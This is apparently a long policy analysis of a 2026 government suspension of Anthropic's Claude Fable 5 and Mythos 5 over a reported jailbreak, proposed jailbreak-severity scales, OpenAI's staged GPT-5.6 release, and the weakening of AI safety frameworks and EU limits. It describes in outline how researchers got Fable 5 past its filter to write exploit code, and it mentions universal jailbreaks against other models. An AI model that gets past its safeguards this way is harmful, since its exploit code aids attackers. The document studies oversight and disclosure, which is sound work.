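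At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

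Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Restoring it before Fable 5 makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos 5 back.

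### What the government feared and how Anthropic answered

The government gave its reasons only in outline. Officials feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the model, and said their information came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The fear was plausible because, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, so anyone who defeated them completely would have Mythos 5 without being vetted.

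Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak today, and said it had acknowledged this at launch. It had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of attack skills.

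The company also complained about the evidence. The government's letter gave no specific details, and officials had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed had prompted the directive. In that report, Fable 5 found a few minor flaws that experts already knew about. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

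By 30 June Anthropic had reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in its tests. It also disclosed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said every model it tried could write the same code, and it named eight models.

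Some outsiders agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request, without payment. She judged the requests defensive, according to programmer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison, 2026). Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the bypass minor at most, while admitting that Techzine knew few of the specifics.

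The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced, but it is weaker on what the bypass could have produced. Weaker models can repeat the results that Amazon's researchers reported, but that doesn't establish whether the same method would have worked on a harder flaw that only Mythos 5 could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but doesn't describe how hard its testers looked for them.

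The exploit code also counts as a failure of the filter under Anthropic's own rules, even if it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's later description of the safeguards sorts security work into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. Writing exploits belongs to the second most dangerous group, which Fable 5 is supposed to block.

### What Anthropic gave, and who confirmed it

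To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It also promised that, for models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards and assign staff to help them. It agreed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the suspension added to this cooperation.

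Most of what the public knows about the settlement comes from Anthropic.

| Point | What Anthropic states | What officials are known to have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The directive | It barred all foreign nationals from both models | A US official confirmed it |
| The cause | Amazon's report of a narrow bypass | A jailbreak that a trusted partner had reported |
| The new filter | It blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases | Nothing |
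| CAISI's verdict | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong" | Nothing |
| The end of the controls | 30 June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed it |
| Early access and threat reporting | Commitments by the company | Lutnick referred only to two weeks of work to ensure "alignment" with US interests |

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers at CAISI judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That is odd, because the old safeguards had just led the government to suspend the model. But the phrase could mean stronger than other companies' safeguards without meaning strong enough for a model this capable. Outsiders can't check what CAISI concluded, because officials had told it that month to stop releasing its assessments.

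### What the 99% covers

The 99% figure applies only to the method in Amazon's report, not to jailbreaks in general. Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials or say how much the testers varied the requests. If the filter stopped, hypothetically, only 70% of requests that sought the same help in a different way, an attacker would soon switch to those, and the 99% would no longer matter. Repeated attempts would also eventually get past a 99% filter, although Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model's answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

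When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. The new filter therefore removes very little risk if Anthropic is right that the bypass was trivial, because a blocked user may get the same help from Opus 4.8. If there is a wider weakness, as the government suspected, a filter aimed at one kind of behaviour probably doesn't fix it. Both sides could cite the 99% figure, but it is poor evidence that the model became safer.

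The filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filters would still be far from anything dangerous. It had made this buffer larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic gave no figure for the additional refusals. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the model handled 20 million coding requests a day and the new filter wrongly stopped one more in every 200, it would block another 100,000 harmless requests a day, including some from users trying to fix the flaws that attackers look for.

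Anthropic and the US government seem not to have agreed on a pass criterion before the launch. Executive Order 14409 was ten days old when Commerce acted, and agencies had until 1 August to set up their classified tests, as Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) noted. Anthropic's launch position implied that a model could stay on sale as long as nobody found a universal jailbreak. The directive implied a much stricter standard, at least for a model this capable. American officials had helped test the safeguards before launch, so the two sides could have discovered their disagreement then.

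### A scale for safeguard failures

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. CNAS had proposed its own four-part assessment on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
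|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add? | Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the material is, and whether it was already available |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth: how many distinct attack tasks it covers | Universality: one prompt, many in one field, or many fields |
| How usable is it? | Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill a working attack takes | Depth: whether it works for one answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task |
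| Who can get it? | Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |

In Anthropic's version, the four scores add up to an overall level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Scorers can raise the result, for example if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

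Adding the scores can hide a serious case. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 for everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each dimension, though the first might give experts a devastating new ability. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting scorers raise the level when a single output is severe enough, such as one that reveals a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

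Applying the draft to Amazon's report would probably have settled the dispute in Anthropic's favour. If other models could do everything the bypass allowed, the capability gain was zero, however easily attackers could copy the method. Officials would have good reason to examine the zero rule closely, though this result doesn't make the scale wrong. Techzine complained that Anthropic is trying to set the rules for the whole industry.

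The baseline for the zero rule also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before any other tool could would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero. This is sensible for old flaws, but less so when the baseline depends on competitors with weak safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that one set of attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 but none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If attackers can get equivalent help from a poorly protected model, a jailbreak of a well-protected one may also score zero.

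A shared scale also does not settle who does the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's draft but object that developers grade their own failures, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to understate those failures. They want an independent clearing house to receive reports, score them and coordinate repairs. They also note that after the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without signing a non-disclosure agreement, while its programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks stayed closed. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, which is plausible given the timing.

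Anthropic's draft has not become a standard in its original form, but in November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic co-founded, published a very similar rating. It scores the same four dimensions from 0 to 3, and capability gain again limits the overall result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the rating before then. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware noted the resemblance but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's version. The White House framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the US government uses either scale.

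### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary preview

OpenAI negotiated with the government before GPT-5.6's public launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had been showing the model to the government for a month and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, at the government's request. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before hostile actors got the model.

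Accounts differ on who chose the 20 partners. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about their participation. Axios reported that the government had approved them, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they got access. A company that needs approval for its customers has accepted something close to a licence, whereas one that only reports them still controls the list. The criteria for approval remained unclear.

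OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran more tests. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that the model would launch publicly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

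The official was right about the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. But when OpenAI agreed to the preview, Fable 5 was still offline under a different legal power, so OpenAI could see what refusing a request might lead to. In the bargaining model, Commerce's willingness to use its power on one developer lowered the next developer's outside option. The directive can't fully explain OpenAI's decision, though, because the company's talks with the government had started earlier.

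OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. The arrangement was still far less disruptive than the suspension, because customers waited thirteen days for something new instead of losing something they already used. The preview settled the timing of the release, but neither side published what the extra tests had to show, so the criterion remained unsettled.

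### The cost of bargaining after launch

A developer that negotiates after launch loses customers' trust during the talks. Anthropic had recently filed for a public share offering, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. As Bove pointed out, investors would worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle quickly, even if it thought the bypass was trivial. Its customers had no part in the talks, but they had to find every internal tool that used the models and switch it to something else.

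The government was also worse off. American security teams lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, including some that were using it to find flaws before attackers did. The directive restricted access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who is dangerous. Its wording permitted an American criminal to use Fable 5 but not a British engineer at Anthropic who was repairing the model's safeguards. Officials also acted three days after launch, by which time anyone who knew of the bypass could have used it.

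The withdrawal may also make companies more hesitant to report bypasses in the future. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so its researchers' report led to the withdrawal of a product that Amazon itself offered.

When the possible harm is large enough, a government can reasonably suspend a model before proving it is dangerous, just as a developer can add safeguards before being sure they are needed. But if attackers can get the same help from other models, suspending one model prevents almost no harm, however dangerous the help is. Officials therefore needed to compare Fable 5 with other models before suspending it, or within a few days at most.

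### What a rule agreed beforehand would have had to say

A rule for these cases would first have to define which failures justify a restriction. For example, the parties could have agreed to restrict access after a jailbreak at level 3 or above and only to repair anything lower. The rule would also have to name someone other than the developer to score jailbreaks. CNAS suggests that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants, test other models and assess the severity. With a deadline of, say, 72 hours, such a process could have established over a weekend whether Amazon's findings were unique to Fable 5.

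The rule would then need responses milder than withdrawal. CNAS's responses range from a simple repair, through identity checks, to cutting off public access. Anthropic already had a system for sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so it could have sent all security work there while the testers investigated. Officials might not have trusted this arrangement, because the dispute was about requests the filters had missed, but it would have kept the model available for everything else.

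The developer would need to know what the repair must achieve before the model can go back on sale. A blocking rate such as 99% should be measured on variants that the oversight body has chosen and the developer hasn't seen. The agreement should also limit how many more harmless requests the model refuses after the repair. Otherwise the developer can reach almost any blocking rate by making the model less useful to its customers.

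Time limits matter most for previews like GPT-5.6's. De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would end in one of a few fixed outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. A developer could exploit this rule by answering questions slowly until the deadline passes. Pausing the clock while the developer owes the testers information would largely prevent that. The rule would also have to state who may use the model during a review, since early access is valuable to the companies that get it.

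None of this would have protected Anthropic unless the government had also promised to follow the procedure before using export controls. A voluntary agreement can't take that power away from the Commerce Department, and officials would insist on an exception for emergencies. The exception could be short, perhaps a 72-hour suspension that lapses unless the government produces written evidence. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Such a law would give officials a more precise tool than a ban on foreign nationals, but unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls, officials could still use them whenever the new process seemed too slow.

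## How agreed limits are relaxed

The parties can change agreed limits, and developers usually keep the right to change their own. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development, but all twelve provide for updates. Many updates are sensible, because some early limits were bound to be wrong when, as Ziosi and colleagues find, there is no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of these models. But the same uncertainty lets a company justify almost any relaxation by saying it has learned more since setting the limit.

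### Where the pressure comes from

A rival's release reduces the good that a developer's own safeguards do. Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent an average of $500 million in harm. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 95% of the attackers whom the first developer turns away switch to it. The safeguards now prevent only $25 million in harm, half of what they cost. The rival can reason in the same way, so neither has much reason to protect its model alone, although both would do a great deal of good by acting together. (These figures are hypothetical, like the others in this part.)

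Launch dates mostly put pressure on testing, because testing comes last. If a developer plans six weeks of tests and training finishes four weeks late, keeping the launch date leaves two weeks. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's framework update of April 2025 came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Anthropic was under similar pressure from its own timetable. According to Anthropic (2026), it finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing had made the tests worse. That is a fair reason for a longer interval, but a three-day delay is weak evidence that the interval had to double.

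Applying a limit costs a company more after launch, because withdrawing a model means losing revenue from paying customers. A share offering can raise that cost. If a delay led investors to mark down a $900 billion company by 2%, they would lose $18 billion, far more than most safeguards cost. The company also has to explain to investors that a firm promise to stop training is a business risk, so its lawyers may prefer to say that it "may" stop rather than that it "will". But investors can also give a company reason to keep its safety commitments, because they can sue over safety claims that turn out to be false.

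Governments compete as well. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a country's companies $1 billion and prevent $3 billion in expected harm, a fifth of it at home. A government that counts only harm to its own citizens would value the delay at $600 million, less than it costs the companies, and let the model go ahead. Fear of losing ground to China helped cut the American review window from 90 days to 30.

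An oversight body that tests models by invitation has a reason to avoid public fights with developers, because a fight over one model could end its access to others. It may also need the developers' engineers to explain whether a standard is workable, and its staff may hope to work for a developer later. Both are familiar routes to regulatory capture.

The last pressure is the cost of compliance, which looks small until a model gets close to the threshold. If a developer sees a 5% chance of needing a $200 million safeguard, its expected cost is only $10 million, but once the safeguard is needed, the developer has to pay the full amount. Compliance can also delay work, as it did when OpenAI tightened its security rules in August 2026. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that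 staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took.

A developer learns most about a standard when it has to apply it, so it may discover that a requirement is pointless just as the requirement becomes burdensome. A late change to the standard is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove bad faith.

### Seven forms and the traces they leave

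| Form | What changes | Trace in the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the threshold | A model needs more ability before safeguards apply | Different levels in the old and new versions |
| Narrowing the wording | A figure disappears, or "will" becomes "may" | Clear only from a line-by-line comparison |
| Weakening the test | Testers make fewer attempts or spend less on each | Test reports, if anyone publishes them; the policy may not change |
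| Lowering the safeguards | The protections no longer have to stop some attackers | Often a footnote or technical annex |
| Moving the baseline | The developer compares its model with newer or riskier ones | At most one amendment; after that the limit moves while the text stays the same |
| Postponing the date | The duty starts later | A new date, which is hard to hide |
| Granting exceptions | The limit stays, but some models or companies don't have to meet it | A letter, contract or separate rule, which may be secret |

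In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found several of these forms when two companies revised their frameworks during the study. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers and government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases to a statement that it "may" do so.

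The second version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the third refers only to "historical rates". If progress was faster in 2025 than in those earlier years, a company could raise the threshold without announcing it by including 2025 in the historical rate. The third version also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is supposed to approve a decision.

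SaferAI acknowledges that a company can change its wording without changing its practice, and that it may have had good reasons for the change. But SaferAI objects that neither company published a change log with its reasons, which would have let outsiders judge them.

A change log helps readers even when it reflects badly on the developer. In October 2024 Anthropic removed two testing rules, which had required it to use 1% of computation for elicitation and to keep a sixfold scaling buffer between tested models and a threshold. It argued that detailed methods go out of date quickly and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer. On the same day it disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Readers could therefore see that the company had dropped a rule it had not fully followed, and could weigh its explanation.

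The log is less useful when an entry is vague. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold went up or down. The revision took effect two weeks before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so readers had good reason to compare the old and new wording themselves.

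### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protection, called ASL-3, for any model that might significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying the model. On 14 May the company changed a footnote to that standard, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

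Before the change, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Afterwards it excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the model's weights, or who can request temporary access. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model.

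Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave two reasons. First, the weapons threshold is about large numbers of people getting an unprotected model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. Second, ASL-3 also applied to a threshold for automating AI research, where the main fear was that the model itself would sabotage the company's work from inside. Anthropic added that relatively few employees would be able to steal a model, but gave no number.

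Critics replied that the group might include a large share of the technical staff. They added that organised criminals, whom the standard still had to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a system that can't withstand an employee with access may not withstand them either. A thief could also sell or publish a stolen model, making it available to the large numbers of people Anthropic was worried about.

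Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before a launch. Under its policy, if its security had fallen short of the old standard, it would have had to use interim measures giving the same level of assurance or, if those failed, delete the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether the change spared the company these expensive steps or whether its security already met the old standard, in which case it had little reason to relax the standard so close to the launch.

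There is also some evidence of caution. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed it, partly to practise the protections early. A company set on avoiding the standard could have argued that the model was below the threshold. But Anthropic justified the footnote with arguments about how attacks might happen, which it could have made a year earlier. It cited no new data and added no other protection against insiders in the same revision, so the footnote looks more like erosion than learning.

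Six weeks earlier, on 31 March, Anthropic had dropped another promise, made in its 2023 policy, to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's main version history did not explicitly mention the removal, although a linked document comparing the versions did. Anthropic explained in the policy's change log that thresholds don't fall neatly into levels, so it would review the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The explanation is reasonable, but the promise would have forced the company to commit to the next limit before it had a model close to that limit.

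### OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could greatly increase overall risk and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI listed most of these conditions when it announced the framework.

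Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. SaferAI worries that, with such clauses in general, a developer that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for everyone else.

The conditions only partly prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 41% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk would rule this out in some cases, but it is easier to meet when the rival is more careless, because most attackers would use the rival's model anyway. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met the condition.

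A footnote in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 contained a clause similar to OpenAI's but looser in two ways. Anthropic could invoke it when a rival was only about to cross a threshold, and it didn't have to stay more protective than the rival. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's third framework also lets the company cite marginal risk relative to competitors when it decides on a release.

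The argument for such clauses is that a fixed standard can put a careful company at a disadvantage without protecting anyone. SaferAI cites the Frontier Model Forum for this argument and suggests that developers may need a way to coordinate. That seems right. The clause is reasonable for one company acting alone, but if all the leading developers adopt it, the least careful of them strongly influences everyone's safeguards.

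In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories, which required testing before a model's release. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules. Fortune described this as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration.

OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting it on 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level. The changes it described would mostly tighten the rules, with more monitoring and earlier work on alignment and security, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had not invoked the clause on rivals to avoid these requirements. Pressure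 close to a threshold can therefore lead a developer to tighten its limits, especially after a public failure like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model above a threshold unless it had the required safeguards. A footnote allowed an exception based on what rivals did, but Anthropic would have had to invoke it openly. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, made the commitment depend on rivals' actions by default.

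Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It states that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It describes the company's own safety goals as public goals and "not hard commitments".

It promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or make AI progress twice as fast:

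- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safeguards as far as it can tell.

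If Anthropic has four close competitors and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. Yet that is probably the most dangerous situation and the one a company should most expect.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. But it also stated that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast about its rivals, before it had to choose between the pledge and its market position.

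Critics can accept that a lone pause might achieve little and still object to a developer withdrawing its pledge to pause. A public pledge puts pressure on rivals and gives governments an example to copy, but it loses most of that value if the developer withdraws it before anyone has tested it. A developer also can't easily know that its rivals would continue if it paused, especially if each is waiting to see what the others do.

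On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached its lower threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. The current policy no longer has that threshold, though it covers some of the same danger under a separate heading on AI systems that could sabotage important work.

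Anthropic has added other protections. It now publishes risk reports covering all its models, and outside experts review some of these reports and may publish their disagreements. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. SaferAI credits the company with explaining the revision at length, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind. But the reports and reviews only partly replace the pledge, because a pause would prevent a risk that they only disclose.

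Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, as an April revision made explicit. It did so in November, postponing its latest model by six weeks, which suggests that the old pledge was not the only thing restraining it. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that would have required the delay.

A smaller change in July shows how hard it is to keep even a new threshold fixed. Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be met if AI progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress without the tools would have fallen to 40% of its old rate and the tools brought it back to 100%, they would have multiplied progress by 2.5, but the model would still be below the threshold. The revision is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means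 that AI could be responsible for most of the company's progress without meeting the threshold.

### The EU's high-risk duties

In 2026, the European Union postponed AI Act rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, but not the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models.

| Duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
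| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying the EU AI Act. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. Parliament and the member states agreed, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the delayed duties would have applied.

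The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires companies to manage risk and keep good data, for example, and the standards were meant to set out how. The European standards bodies had been due to deliver them in April 2025. Without them, companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

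More than 100 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes to digital law. Their strongest argument about the delay is that the Act never made its duties depend on standards. A bank, for example, can test its credit model for bias without a European standard. Company employees also hold many seats on the committees that write the standards, so tying the duties to the standards would reward the industry for working slowly.

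The delay may also exempt some systems well beyond the new start date. The Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A hiring tool first sold in October 2027 may therefore escape the duties for years, although the original timetable would have covered it.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start as soon as the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies certainty and stop the standards bodies from delaying the law any further, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early.

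### Diesel cars and the factor of 2.1

In 2015, the EU relaxed a much more exact limit. Since September 2014, it had limited new diesel car models to 80 milligrams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. But the official test took place in a laboratory, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had found that modern diesels emitted about seven times the limit on the road.

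The Commission was preparing a road test when, in September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to recognise the laboratory test. On 28 October a committee of national officials decided how far a car could exceed the legal limit in the road test by setting a "conformity factor", a number by which testers multiply the limit.

| | Factor | Permitted emissions per km |
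|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 1.0 | 80 mg |
| Commission's proposal for the first stage | 1.6 | 128 mg |
| What the committee agreed, for new models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg |
| Second stage, for new models from January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg |

The increase from 1.6 to 2.1 allows a million cars, each driven 15,000 kilometres a year, to emit another 600 tonnes of nitrogen oxides annually.

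Supporters had two good arguments. Portable equipment on a moving car is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so some allowance was fair. And a car emitting 168 milligrams was far cleaner than the ones on sale, so the Commission could present the decision as a big improvement. Manufacturers also said they needed time to redesign their cars.

Critics replied that the manufacturers had known about the 80-milligram limit since 2007. Measurement error also explained only part of the 110% allowance. The second stage allowed 50% for error, which the Commission later cut to 43% and then to 10%. The rest of the 110% was a concession to cars that couldn't meet the limit. The allowance also resolved all the uncertainty in the manufacturers' favor. If the error was 30%, a regulator who wanted to be sure that cars met the limit would have failed any that measured above about 62 milligrams. AI developers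 take this stricter approach when they leave a safety margin below a capability threshold.

In February 2016 a motion in the European Parliament to block the decision failed by 317 votes to 323. Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled for the cities, finding that the Commission had no power to change the limit in this way, because only Parliament and the member states could amend an essential part of the law. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the ruling because the cities weren't directly affected and so had no right to sue. It did not decide whether the factor was lawful.

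The factor of 2.1 stayed in force throughout the dispute and had expired by the final ruling. Anyone who read only the main law would have seen a limit of 80 milligrams the whole time. An AI agreement could be relaxed in the same way if it kept a strict threshold in its main text and put a generous allowance for measurement error in a technical annex.

### Telling revision from erosion

Four questions help distinguish a justified revision from an erosion of the limit: whether there was new evidence, how close the change was to a release or deadline, who approved it, and whether it added other protections. The table applies these questions to the five main cases.

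| Case | New evidence | Timing | Approval | Protection added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security standard | Arguments, but no new data | 8 days before Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's board | None against insiders |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | None; it prepares for a future event | The day before OpenAI released its o3 model | OpenAI | Conditions on using the clause |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | A forecast about rivals | 2 weeks after it reported difficulty ruling out a threshold | Anthropic's board | Risk reports and outside review |
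| EU high-risk duties | Missing standards | 6 days before the duties applied | Parliament and member states | A ban on AI tools for making fake intimate images |
| Diesel factor | Measurement error, but less than the allowance | Almost 2 years before the road test applied | National officials; a veto in Parliament failed | The road test itself |

Evidence should count most in judging whether a limit was relaxed for good reason, and it has to be about the part of the limit that changed. Proof that portable measuring equipment can be off by 30% justifies letting results exceed the limit by 30%, not 110%. It also helps to ask whether the people who set the limit could have made the same argument then. If so, they have probably changed their minds about the burden of complying rather than the risk.

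Timing alone does not show whether a revision is justified. If a company releases a major model every three months, a revision on a random date has about a one in three chance of falling in the month before a release. The chance of it falling in the eight days before a release is about 9%, so a revision that close is more suspicious. It still isn't proof, because companies also find mistakes in their rules while preparing for a release. An early change can be unjustified too. The diesel committee acted almost two years ahead and still agreed to a larger relaxation than measurement error could justify.

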